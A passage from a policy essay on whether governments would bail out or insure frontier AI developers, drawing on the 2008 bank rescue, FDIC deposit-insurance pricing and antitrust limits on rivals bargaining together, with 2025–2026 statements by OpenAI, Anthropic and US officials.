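In a longer statement on November 6, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. "If we screw up and can’t fix it, we should fail," he added, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue*. He made an exception for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. He also liked the idea of a national reserve of computing power, provided it served the government and not private companies.

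David Sacks of the White House ruled out a federal bailout the same day. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Unnamed officials said the next day that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Sacks's reasoning closely resembles Acharya and Yorulmazer's account of a single failed bank, which a healthy competitor can absorb. It makes his refusal believable if one developer fails, but gives no reason to refuse if all five are in trouble. When Sacks warned of a recession later that month, Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, thought the warning laid the groundwork for a bailout. Sacks had not offered one, but if he was right about the recession, a future official would have a strong motive to reverse his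 refusal.

On November 18, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sacks to ask whether the administration had prepared any "explicit or implicit backstop" for an AI company (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Sacks had not answered by late January, when Warren (2026) wrote to Altman. She argued that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI but not industry-wide guarantees, which would also benefit OpenAI. In a letter to the White House nine days before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked for a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to be extended to AI data centres. It also proposed grants, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of electrical grid equipment.

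Warren suspected OpenAI of deliberately tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to save it. Her letters show that OpenAI wanted public money for construction, but they don't establish that motive. A developer can benefit from seeming too big to fail even if it never planned to seem that way, and Leicht thinks developers still have a strategic interest in exploiting that perception.

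### Whether a refusal binds anyone

By late 2026 some Democrats wanted Congress to refuse a backstop too. On October 29, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a House resolution against rescuing insolvent AI companies, or financial firms that had lent to them. The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency loans, capital injections and debt guarantees, and says such companies should go through ordinary bankruptcy. Democrats won both houses days later, and Casar has said he wants an early vote in the new Congress.

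In a mid-November Wall Street Journal article, *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) similarly urged Congress to make clear, before any crisis, that taxpayers would not bail the industry out. He wrote that companies were investing nearly $1 trillion in AI that year, much of it borrowed through structures that hide who bears the risk. A scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia had just cut the industry's value by $500 billion in six days. Schiff also warned that developers could be liable for damage done by their AI agents, and said companies should borrow on the understanding that nobody else would bear these risks.

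None of these statements has legal force. Sacks's was a social media post, and Schiff did not name a bill. Manríquez (2026) explains in *‘Let Them Fail’* that the House resolution would not change any law even if it passed, and that it lapses in January 2027 unless someone reintroduces it. Without a new vote of Congress, the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans with the Treasury secretary's approval, and the Treasury can use a separate fund with the president's consent.

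The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricts rescues by barring the Federal Reserve from using emergency loans to save a single failing company. It still allows lending programmes that are open to many borrowers, and the Federal Reserve used that power widely in 2020. The law therefore restricts rescues less when many companies fail together than when one fails alone. According to Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, this pattern would encourage companies to take similar risks.

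Emergency loans would also suit a market crash better than an AI disaster. A loan can help a sound company survive a shortage of cash, but it does little for a company that owes victims ten times what it owns. To pay $450 billion of damages, the government would almost certainly need money from Congress. A pledge by Congress therefore matters more for harm to the public than for bad debts, but it would also be harder to keep, because the people asking for help would be injured or ruined through no fault of their own.

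Congress could turn its pledge into a statute, but a later Congress could repeal it. Schiff recalls that members of both parties reluctantly approved the bank rescue in 2008, when the country was close to financial disaster. A statute would still help a little, since repealing it would take time and require a public vote. The study by Berndt and colleagues suggests that lenders respond when a government changes its rules and institutions, but there is less reason to think they respond to declarations.

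Some help could arrive without anyone deciding on a rescue. Private credit firms have lent heavily to AI projects, and many of their parent companies own life insurers that hold such loans. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that if one of those insurers fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. The money would not go to AI companies, but insurers that expect it could be more willing to lend. Critics also use "bailout" for subsidies to companies that are still healthy. In November, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) applied it to a bill on construction permits in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. Such help can enrich a developer, but it does not show what the government would do after a disaster.

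### Saving the company or paying its victims

A government can compensate victims and still let the company fail. The table shows who would bear the losses from the $500 billion disaster under four responses, in billions of dollars. The owners' losses include the future profits that bankruptcy would destroy.

| Government's response | Owners lose | Victims receive | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
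| Does nothing | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Pays victims what the company cannot | 150 | 500 | 450 |
| Pays all the company's liabilities | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Caps the company's liability at 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Paying the victims directly costs taxpayers almost as much as paying the company's liabilities, but the owners still lose everything, so they keep whatever incentive they had to be careful. Paying the liabilities removes that incentive. A cap on liability passed after the disaster also rescues the company. It costs the government nothing because the victims bear the losses above the cap, so a promise to spend no taxpayers' money on a bailout would not rule it out.

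Under pressure, Congress has rescued companies and compensated victims in the same law. The Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act became law eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It gave airlines $5 billion and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and set up a fund for the injured and the families of the dead, who gave up most rights to sue if they claimed from it. Each measure had its own justification, but legislators had to vote on them as a package. After an AI disaster, a developer's best chance of a rescue might be a bill that also compensated the victims.

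The Casar resolution separates helping victims from rescuing companies. It promises support for people hurt by a market crash, such as laid-off workers and pensioners, but doesn't discuss people harmed by an AI model. Its supporters could consistently vote for a fund that paid people harmed by a model while the developer went bankrupt. They would find it harder to justify paying the developer's liabilities, because that would keep an insolvent company alive. Schiff's position also leaves room for public cover, since he has proposed federal reinsurance for natural disasters.

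## How large banks got uniform rescue terms and lower charges

In October 2008, a month after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the US Treasury put $125 billion into nine large banks on identical terms. Lenders to big American banks had long expected such a rescue. The money kept the banks solvent and did not compensate anyone they had harmed, so it was not the kind of backstop proposed for AI. But officials faced one of the same choices, whether to charge every company the same price or charge riskier ones more, and they were dealing with an industry they could not let fail.

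### Nine banks in one afternoon

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson phoned the nine chief executives on October 12 and asked them to come to Washington the next day. They met at 3 p.m., and all nine had signed by 6:25. SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), a report by the rescue programme's inspector general, quotes talking points drafted for Paulson. These included a warning to any bank that disliked the offer that "your regulator will require it anyway". One regulator told the inspector general that officials had urged the banks to accept without forcing them, but one banker came away thinking they had no choice.

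The size of each investment depended mainly on the size of the bank. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo received $25 billion each, and Bank of America $15 billion. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch received $10 billion each, Bank of New York Mellon $3 billion and State Street $2 billion.

In return, the Treasury got preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam 2021) gives the rate as 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that. The Treasury also got warrants, which let it buy ordinary shares later at roughly their price before the deal, up to an amount equal to 15 percent of its investment. A bank that took $25 billion therefore owed $1.25 billion a year in dividends, and the Treasury could buy $3.75 billion of its shares. If the share price doubled, the Treasury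 would gain $3.75 billion on the warrants. Smaller banks could apply on the same terms, and 707 institutions eventually took part.

One executive remembered others at the meeting calling the rescue funds "cheap money". Valuers hired by the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had set up to monitor the rescue, agreed. The panel's *Valuing Treasury's Acquisitions* (2009) compares what the Treasury paid with the market value of what it received. The table shows the results for six of the nine banks.

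| Bank | Treasury paid | Estimated value received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | $10.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 42% |
| Citigroup | $25.0 billion | $15.5 billion | 38% |
| Goldman Sachs | $10.0 billion | $7.5 billion | 25% |
| JPMorgan Chase | $25.0 billion | $20.6 billion | 18% |
| Bank of America | $15.0 billion | $12.5 billion | 17% |
| Wells Fargo | $25.0 billion | $23.2 billion | 7% |

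Morgan Stanley got six times the subsidy that Wells Fargo did for each dollar invested, because the same 5 percent dividend was a much better deal for a bank that investors thought might fail. The Treasury then modelled its deals with two companies in worse trouble closely on the one it had designed for healthy banks. It put another $20 billion into Citigroup in November and received about $10 billion of value, and it put $40 billion into the insurer AIG and received about $15 billion.

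In the eight deals with supposedly healthy banks that the panel examined, the Treasury received securities worth an average of $78 for every $100 it paid. Some private investors had done better. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had invested in Goldman Sachs a few weeks earlier and received securities worth $110 for every $100. Mitsubishi received $91 for every $100 it invested in Morgan Stanley.

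The Treasury recovered $226.8 billion on the $204.9 billion it invested through the programme. This profit does not show that the price was fair, because the Treasury had taken on the risk of large losses.

### Who gained from the rescue

Veronesi and Zingales (2009), in *Paulson's Gift*, used market reactions to estimate the value of the rescue. They compared the banks' share prices, and the cost of insuring their debts against default, on the Friday before the announcement and the Tuesday after it. To remove the effect of other news, they adjusted for movements in the stock market and at GE Capital, a large lender outside the plan. They estimated that the plan increased the banks' value by $131 billion and cost taxpayers $25 billion to $47 billion.

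Most of the gain, about $119 billion, went to the banks' creditors. Ordinary shareholders as a group lost about $3 billion. JPMorgan's shareholders lost $34 billion, while Morgan Stanley's gained $11 billion and those of Citigroup and Goldman Sachs gained about $8 billion each. These figures depend on price changes over two trading days during a panic. Mitsubishi also completed its investment in Morgan Stanley around then, which may account for some of that bank's gain. But the panel's valuers used a different method and also found that weaker banks got more.

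In a part of the same plan that was closer to a backstop, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, offered to guarantee banks' new debts for up to three years. At first it charged every bank 0.75 percent a year. If investors would have charged a shaky bank 4.75 percent a year to insure the same debt, for example, the guarantee would have saved it 4 percentage points, or $400 million a year on $10 billion of borrowing. Veronesi and Zingales put the total subsidy at $11 billion, of which Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley received $8.6 billion. In November the FDIC began to vary the fee by how long the debt lasted, but not by how risky the bank was.

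Veronesi and Zingales judged the Treasury's plan a reasonable compromise despite its lenient terms. They estimated that bankruptcy would have destroyed 22 percent of a bank's value, so preventing it created more wealth than the plan took from taxpayers. They held this view even though they had considered cheaper alternatives, including one in which lenders would have swapped some of their debt for shares. In the bargaining model, the deal created a large gain, and the banks' side, mostly their lenders, kept nearly all of it.

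### Why every bank got the same terms

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the inspector general that officials treated the nine banks alike to avoid marking any of them as weak. Banks depend on lenders who can withdraw their money at short notice. If the Treasury had charged Morgan Stanley 12 percent and Wells Fargo 6 percent, Morgan Stanley's lenders might have taken the higher rate as a warning and withdrawn their money. The banks also owed one another large sums, so one bank's failure could have ruined the others.

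Speed was another reason for uniform terms. Standard contracts let the Treasury sign up nine banks in an afternoon and hundreds more within months. The Congressional Oversight Panel pointed out that the same contracts prevented the Treasury from setting special conditions for a bank with special problems. The panel did not decide whether the reasons for uniformity justified the subsidy.

Officials also wanted strong banks to join, which limited how much the officials could charge. The first nine banks could hardly refuse, but the smaller banks that followed could, and a strong bank would not volunteer to pay much more than private investors demanded. A single price low enough to attract strong banks was therefore far too low for weak ones.

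The banks did not have to ask for uniform terms. According to Veronesi and Zingales, who cite a newspaper report from the time, the plan took the chief executives completely by surprise. The banks' importance to the economy explains the rescue, and probably much of its generosity, because officials thought the financial system might collapse. The officials' fear of stigma and need for haste explain the single price better than pressure from the banks does.

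### Why HSBC could refuse

Britain announced its own plan on October 8. The government wanted all the major banks to raise more capital and offered public money to those that needed it. HSBC, the largest, declined the money and used the group's own funds to strengthen its British arm. Barclays raised billions from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. The government ended up owning large parts of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and of the new group formed by Lloyds and HBOS, which were in the most trouble.

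In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argue that HSBC could defy the British government because it earned most of its money elsewhere. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo were also healthy, but their future depended on the American market, which made them dependent on American regulators. In their account, structural power depends on how much each side needs the other, so a bank that is vital to its home country can still be in a weak position if it has no other large market.

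The difference affected taxpayers because healthy banks were good investments. JPMorgan Chase repaid its $25 billion in full after about eight months, having paid roughly $800 million in dividends. The Treasury then sold its JPMorgan warrants for another $950 million. Britain had no such income from HSBC to offset its losses. It lost roughly £10 billion of the £45.5 billion it put into RBS, selling its last shares in 2025, although it made a small profit on Lloyds.

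HSBC's refusal accounts for only part of this gap. RBS was in terrible condition, and Britain would have lost money on it whatever HSBC did. The British government also imposed tougher terms on the banks it rescued, including a 12 percent dividend on its preference shares. But the comparison undermines the idea that big banks simply dictated the American terms. The US government mostly dictated them on October 13, although they were generous to the banks.

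Woll (2016), who also compared national bank rescues, argues instead that banks had the most power where they did nothing together, because the government then had to stabilise the economy alone. In Denmark, where the banks were organised, they agreed in October 2008 to pay up to 35 billion kroner, then about $6 billion, towards the cost of a state guarantee that protected their depositors and lenders. This complicates the five-developer example, in which companies do better by negotiating together. An industry body can make joint demands, but it also makes it easier for the government to collect a joint contribution.

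### Sixty years at one price

The FDIC charged every bank the same rate for almost sixty years. Panic can explain identical terms set over a weekend, but not a flat rate that lasted that long. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) traces the flat rate to the 1933 law that created the agency. The rate began at about 8.3 cents a year per $100 of deposits. Careful banks subsidised reckless ones, as in the flat-charge example.

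The flat rate lasted until hundreds of banks failed in the 1980s and early 1990s and drained the insurance fund. In 1990 the FDIC recommended charging banks according to risk, and the following year Congress required it to do so. The new system began in January 1993 and sorted banks into nine groups by how much capital they had and how government examiners rated them. The safest group paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents. A sound bank with $1 billion of deposits therefore paid $2.3 million a year, while a bank of the same size that was close to failure paid only $3.1 million.

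The FDIC knew that this range was too narrow to reflect the differences in risk. But it had to refill the fund, and most of the money had to come from the safest group because most banks were in it. It also worried that charging weak banks the full cost of their risk would make them fail and leave the fund to cover the losses, so the weakest banks paid only part of that cost.

The safest banks did not get everything they wanted either. The FDIC asked whether to create a cheaper category for banks that posed hardly any risk, and most of the 108 letters it received were in favour, though they disagreed on who should qualify. The FDIC decided against it because every other bank would have had to pay more.

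### Free insurance in good times

Congress had told the FDIC to build the fund to at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. The banks' fund reached that level in 1995, and the lowest rate fell to zero in January 1996, according to the FDIC. A law passed later that year stopped the agency from charging sound, well-run banks anything while the fund stayed at or above its target. Garnett and colleagues write that more than 95 percent of insured institutions paid nothing for almost ten years. The FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in its history of the 2008 crisis, gives the more cautious figure of at least 90 percent.

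The law treated premiums as a way to fill the deposit insurance fund, not as the price of a risk. Once the fund was full, a bank could take on more deposits, or lend them more riskily, without paying any premium until examiners lowered its rating. New banks could get insured deposits without ever having contributed. Insured deposits grew faster than the fund, which fell from 1.33 percent of insured deposits at the end of 1996 to 1.21 percent ten years later.

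Congress let the FDIC charge every bank again from 2007, but it also gave credits to banks that had helped to rebuild the fund in the 1990s. These credits offset much of the new income, so the fund had barely grown by the time the crisis began. By the end of 2009 it had a deficit of $20.9 billion. The gap in charges before 2007 was not the main cause, because keeping the fund at its 1996 level relative to deposits would have added only about $5 billion by early 2008, and the fund's balance then fell by more than $70 billion. During the recession, when banks could least afford it, the FDIC had to raise its rates and make them pay $45.7 billion of premiums in advance.

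Sound banks paid nothing for insurance, whether they were in a small town or on Wall Street. The episode shows that an industry with thousands of members, none of which could threaten the government alone, can win free cover when the insurance fund looks full and several years have passed without failures.

### The fund that Congress dropped

After the 2008 rescue, Congress considered making large financial companies pay in advance for the next one. In December 2009, the House passed a bill that would have charged them to build a fund of up to $150 billion. A Senate version proposed $50 billion. The government would have used the money to close a large failing company in an orderly way.

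Opponents called the proposed fund a bailout fund. Senator Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, argued that setting money aside would guarantee future bailouts. The Treasury preferred to collect money after a failure. In May 2010 the Senate removed the fund by 93 votes to 5, and the final Dodd-Frank Act did not restore it. Under the act, the FDIC borrows from the Treasury to close a large failing financial company and repays the loan from the company's assets. If the assets don't cover the loan, the FDIC charges other large financial companies.

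Congress had replaced a premium with recoupment after a crisis. This suits the riskiest companies, because one that fails never pays, and it leaves the government to collect when it has most reason to go easy on the survivors. The change spared large banks years of payments, but lobbying alone probably doesn't explain the Senate's 93 to 5 vote, since many of the senators who supported it thought they were being tough on the banks.

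A few weeks later, negotiators from the two chambers also dropped a $19 billion levy on large banks and hedge funds, which they had added only days earlier to cover the cost of the act, because several Republican senators whose votes they needed objected. They replaced the money by ending the 2008 rescue programme early and raising the deposit fund's minimum from 1.15 to 1.35 percent of insured deposits. Banks with less than $10 billion of assets did not have to pay for the increase, so larger banks paid for it through a surcharge that began in 2016.

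### Capital rules since 2023

Large banks have had more success influencing capital rules, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from its shareholders. Shareholders' money absorbs losses before lenders or taxpayers lose anything, so a capital requirement has some of the same effect as a high attachment point. Banks complain that shareholder funding is more expensive than borrowing.

In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules to carry out the last part of an international agreement known as Basel III. They estimated that the rules would raise the capital large banks needed by about 16 percent on average. The banks ran television advertisements saying that the rules would make mortgages and business loans more expensive, and their trade groups prepared to challenge them in court. In March 2024 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, told Congress to expect broad changes.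 That September the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, outlined a version that would have raised requirements for the biggest banks by 9 percent, but regulators never issued it.

In November 2025, the Trump administration's regulators completed a rule, separate from the 2023 plan, that relaxed a limit on the largest banks' total borrowing. In March 2026 they proposed a replacement for that plan. Together with changes to an extra requirement for the very largest banks, the replacement would slightly lower total requirements, which the 2023 plan would have raised.

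The banks' influence looks like the structural power that Lindblom described. Their main argument was that higher requirements would mean less lending, and every large bank gained from a lower average requirement, whatever its own risk. They also lobbied hard, so it is difficult to separate structural power from the power of lobbying. But housing and civil rights groups also objected to the plan's treatment of mortgages, and some of the Fed's own governors had voted against the plan from the start. An election also replaced several of the officials who supported it.

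The reversal also took nearly three years, and the same banks had lost many similar arguments in the decade after 2008. During that decade, regulators raised capital requirements substantially and imposed a surcharge on only the largest banks. Large banks seem to do worst when the public is angry with them and better once it has lost interest.

### When larger banks paid more

After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC estimated that protecting their uninsured depositors had cost $16.3 billion, which it had to recover from the banking industry. The law let it consider which kinds of bank had benefited. It charged banks according to their uninsured deposits, excluding the first $5 billion at each banking group. A group with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid about 0.134 percent a year on $100 billion of them, or roughly $134 million a year for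 two years.

Only 114 banking groups had to pay. The FDIC expected those with more than $50 billion of assets to provide over 95 percent of the money, and no bank with less than $5 billion of assets paid anything. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had to pay for failures they had not caused, and the two banks that had caused them no longer existed. This suggests that large banks cannot always dictate the terms.

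The FDIC had made a similar choice in 2009, when it needed $5.5 billion quickly. It first planned to charge banks based on their domestic deposits. After banks commented, it charged them mainly based on their assets minus their core capital, which moved part of the bill to larger banks because they rely less on domestic deposits. Dodd-Frank made a similar change to ordinary premiums starting in 2011, and the share paid by banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose from about 70 percent to about 80 percent.

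Small banks helped shape what large banks are charged. There are thousands of small banks, in nearly every congressional district, and legislators from both parties like to be seen helping them. In 2023, their trade association argued that community banks should not pay for mistakes at Silicon Valley Bank. Politicians can please small banks by charging large ones, which are too few to outweigh them politically.

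Frontier developers have no such group of small competitors under the same scheme. If a backstop covered only five companies, none of them would lobby to put more of the cost on the biggest. Smaller AI companies might do so if they were covered too, and so might businesses that build products on the big developers' models. But many of those businesses would also want the developers' cover to be cheap, because a developer could pass its premium on to them.

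### What carries over to AI developers

The best reason for giving banks identical terms in 2008 was the fear of starting a run. That fear hardly applies to a backstop for AI developers agreed before a disaster, because developers do not hold deposits that customers can withdraw overnight. If the government charged one developer three times as much as another, the one charged more might lose customers and pay more to borrow, but its models would still work. Some customers might even move to safer developers, which would be useful. The case for identical terms would be stronger after a disaster, especially if lenders were already refusing to refinance a developer's data centres.

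The FDIC was able to charge banks by risk without frightening depositors because it restricted disclosure of each bank's risk classification, which rests partly on examiners' confidential ratings. This can work among thousands of banks, but with five AI developers, some of which publish accounts, outsiders could probably work out who was paying more.

Bank regulators also had powers and information that no AI agency has. Paulson's warning was believable because regulators could order a bank to raise capital. The FDIC could set premiums using regular examinations, standard financial reports and the cost of many earlier failures. Even so, it took sixty years to begin charging by risk, and its first risk-based rates differed by only 8 cents per $100. A new AI agency would know much less and might have to start with flat prices.

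The government would have less reason, however, to protect weak developers by keeping charges flat. The FDIC undercharged its weakest banks partly because a full premium could have made them fail. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay $60 million a year, the expected cost of developer C in the flat-charge example, without much trouble. A small developer might struggle, and officials would then have to decide whether they wanted it to stay in business at the public's risk.

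American developers depend on Washington much as JPMorgan Chase did, so the government could probably resist any one of them. HSBC's example suggests that this advantage would shrink if the developers earned most of their money abroad and could build their data centres there.

A fund that developers paid into beforehand would protect taxpayers better than a promise to charge developers later, but opponents could easily call it a bailout fund, as they did in 2010. After the uproar over OpenAI's remarks in November 2025, few politicians would want to vote for a fund with that label. A scheme without a fund might then pass more easily, even though taxpayers would have to put up the money first.

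If a fund did exist, developers could use the argument that won banks years without premiums, which is that a full fund needs no more money. Serious AI disasters may be rare, so the fund could grow for a long time without paying out, and each year without a payout would make further premiums look less necessary. But premiums also pay for the government's promise to cover losses larger than the fund. Suppose the fund held $10 billion from developers and the government had promised to cover losses up to $100 billion. If premiums stopped because the fund was full, developers would get the other $90 billion of cover for free.

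## Whether rival AI developers can bargain together

Safe and risky companies have no reason to argue over government cover that is free, which may be one reason banks found free cover easy to defend. AI developers would also need terms they could all support, because a joint threat to withhold models works only if every developer sticks to it. The flat-charge example showed that their interests conflict.

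### Why a common position tends to be flat and cheap

In that example, covering developers A, B and C has an expected cost to the government of $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year. Suppose the government would otherwise charge each developer its own expected cost. A flat charge of $30 million each would cover the total, but only C would want it. B would accept a flat charge of up to $20 million, and A would accept no more than $10 million. If the government charged $10 million each, it would collect $30 million against expected costs of $90 million, and taxpayers would cover the other $60 million.

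The other two can't outvote A, because A could sign a separate deal. The government would then keep access to at least one developer's models, which removed most of the group's leverage in the five-developer example. The safest developer therefore sets the highest flat price a united group can ask for.

Requiring every developer to agree costs taxpayers most when some developers are far more dangerous than others, which is also when risk-based premiums would be most useful. If three developers' expected costs were close together, at $28 million, $30 million and $32 million, all three could accept a flat charge of $28 million, and taxpayers would lose only $6 million.

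A lenient price can also be risk-based. The government could collect the same $30 million by giving everyone a two-thirds discount on risk-based premiums. A would pay about $3 million, B about $7 million and C $20 million. A and B would prefer this to a flat $10 million each, and C would not. But the disagreement shrinks as the total falls. When the group pays $90 million, the choice between flat and risk-based charges changes A's bill by $20 million. When it pays $30 million, the difference is less than $7 million, and when it pays nothing, all three pay the same under either method. Developers who want to avoid a quarrel therefore have a reason to ask for cover that is free or nearly free.

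Other assumptions would let the group agree on a higher price.

| What changes | Highest flat charge all three accept | Yearly cost to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | $60 million |
| Developers are unsure how officials will rate them | $22 million | $24 million |
| Getting a risk rating costs each developer $15 million | $25 million | $15 million |
| Keeping out a new competitor is worth $20 million to each | $30 million | Nothing |

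In the second row, each developer sees a 60 percent chance of getting the right rating and a 20 percent chance of each of the other two. A then expects a risk-based premium of 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = $22 million. If the developers had no idea how officials would rate them, each would expect to pay $30 million, and all could accept a flat charge that covered the full cost. But if all three were overconfident and expected the safest rating, all three would ask for risk-based premiums.

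To rate a company, inspectors need to see how it trains and tests its models, and the company may fear for its trade secrets. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so it would probably have less to lose from a rating than a more secretive competitor.

C could also pay the others to agree. With a flat charge of $25 million, A loses $15 million, B loses $5 million and C gains $35 million. C could compensate both and still be $15 million ahead, which is the amount taxpayers lose. Such payments would let the group agree on any flat charge below $30 million. C might make them through cheap computing power or a generous licence, but they would be hard to hide and could break competition law.

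The last row of the table is the most worrying for competition. A charge of $30 million is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could keep a start-up out of the market, so established developers might support a flat charge that costs taxpayers nothing. Critics already suspect AI companies of wanting rules because they keep out smaller competitors. In August 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

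These figures assume that the alternative is risk-based cover. If the alternative is no cover, A will compare the flat charge with the risk of bankruptcy and might willingly pay $30 million. The group could then unite without a subsidy.

### What American law lets rivals do together

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm, but they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that courts could treat a joint pause in AI development this way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop releasing products. A joint refusal to supply models until the government offered cheap cover would also be an agreement to withhold products,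 and its justification would be much weaker than safety.

Rival developers might not be able to justify joint bargaining on safety grounds. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Companies that lose antitrust cases can owe three times the damage they caused. A friendly administration could not fully protect them, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue.

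Antitrust law treats lobbying very differently. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases, competitors can jointly ask the government for laws that benefit them. In the 1961 case, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. In the 1965 case, large coal companies and a miners' union had asked the Labor Secretary to set a high minimum wage for firms selling coal to a federal power agency, and small mines struggled to pay it. The court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not break antitrust law, even if their purpose is to eliminate competitors. AI developers could therefore hire one lobbyist, draft one backstop bill and testify for it together, even if they hoped its flat premium would keep out start-ups.

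The doctrine does not protect a boycott. In 1983, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, DC agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their hourly pay. The city gave in within weeks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case against the lawyers, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled for the FTC. The lawyers were free to campaign for higher pay, but not to agree to withhold their services to get it.

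That case closely resembles the joint bargaining in the five-developer example, where the developers gained $32.5 billion by threatening together to withdraw their models. American law would probably forbid them to agree on that threat, but they could still legally try to convince Congress that the country could not do without them.

Developers could also copy one another's refusals without any agreement, because parallel decisions alone do not prove a conspiracy. Because there are only five companies and they watch one another closely, this could work almost as well as a secret deal, though any of them could stop at any time.

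The law is less clear about talks with an agency that sells the cover, because lower courts disagree on whether Noerr-Pennington still applies when the government acts as a buyer or seller rather than a lawmaker. If the developers owned a mutual insurer, a 1945 law might also matter. It exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust rules where states regulate it, but it does not exempt boycotts. Developers could perhaps use a mutual to agree on what cover to buy, but they would be unwise to use it to plan a refusal to supply.

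### A liability shield that divided the developers

In April 2026, OpenAI was supporting SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected frontier developers from liability when a model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This included disasters in which someone used AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would lose the protection only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no way of enforcing the plan, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

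Under the bill's threshold, a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage might have owed all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion might have owed nothing. The bill worked rather like a backstop with an attachment point of $1 billion, except that the victims would have borne the loss instead of the government.

Anthropic opposed the bill, even though rivals should find this kind of protection easy to agree on. The protection was free, applied to every frontier developer, and ignored differences in risk. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report serious incidents, and would have made them liable when their models seriously harmed children.

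The unanimity argument fails here because it assumes each developer cares only about what it pays, when it may also care about what its rivals pay. If A pays $10 million a year and C pays $60 million, A has a $50 million cost advantage. Free protection for both would save A $10 million but eliminate that advantage. For companies this large, the money probably matters less than reputation. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and it would have looked strange asking to be excused from liability for mass deaths.

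Anthropic also had little protection to lose by opposing the bill, which experts told Munis was unlikely to pass. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities usually face liability whatever their state of mind. SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. A later list of state frontier AI laws includes a different Illinois measure, SB 315.

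OpenAI's spokesperson defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. The company also hoped that state laws would shape a national framework. It was therefore asking for terms that would apply to the whole industry, though not all of the industry supported it.

The same was true of OpenAI's reported suggestion in July 2026 that the public own 5 percent of each leading developer. At the private valuations from March, that stake would have been worth about $42 billion in OpenAI and $19 billion in Anthropic. A company that expects to give something up has good reason to want its rivals to give up the same, so that it is not put at a disadvantage. Uniform terms can therefore come from rivalry as well as from cooperation. The stake would have been flat in the sense that a dangerous developer would hand over the same percentage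 as a safe one. But a reported idea from one company is not a joint offer, and it is little evidence of what the others would have accepted, whether or not OpenAI had a backstop in mind.

### Asking to slow down together

Developers came closer to a common position when they discussed slowing down. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers did the same and could prove it. Felstead explains that a company that paused on its own would face little antitrust risk but would also achieve little, because a less careful company could take the lead. A court would use the commitments and checks needed to make a joint pause work as evidence of an illegal agreement.

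In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access to its staff, models and training methods, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

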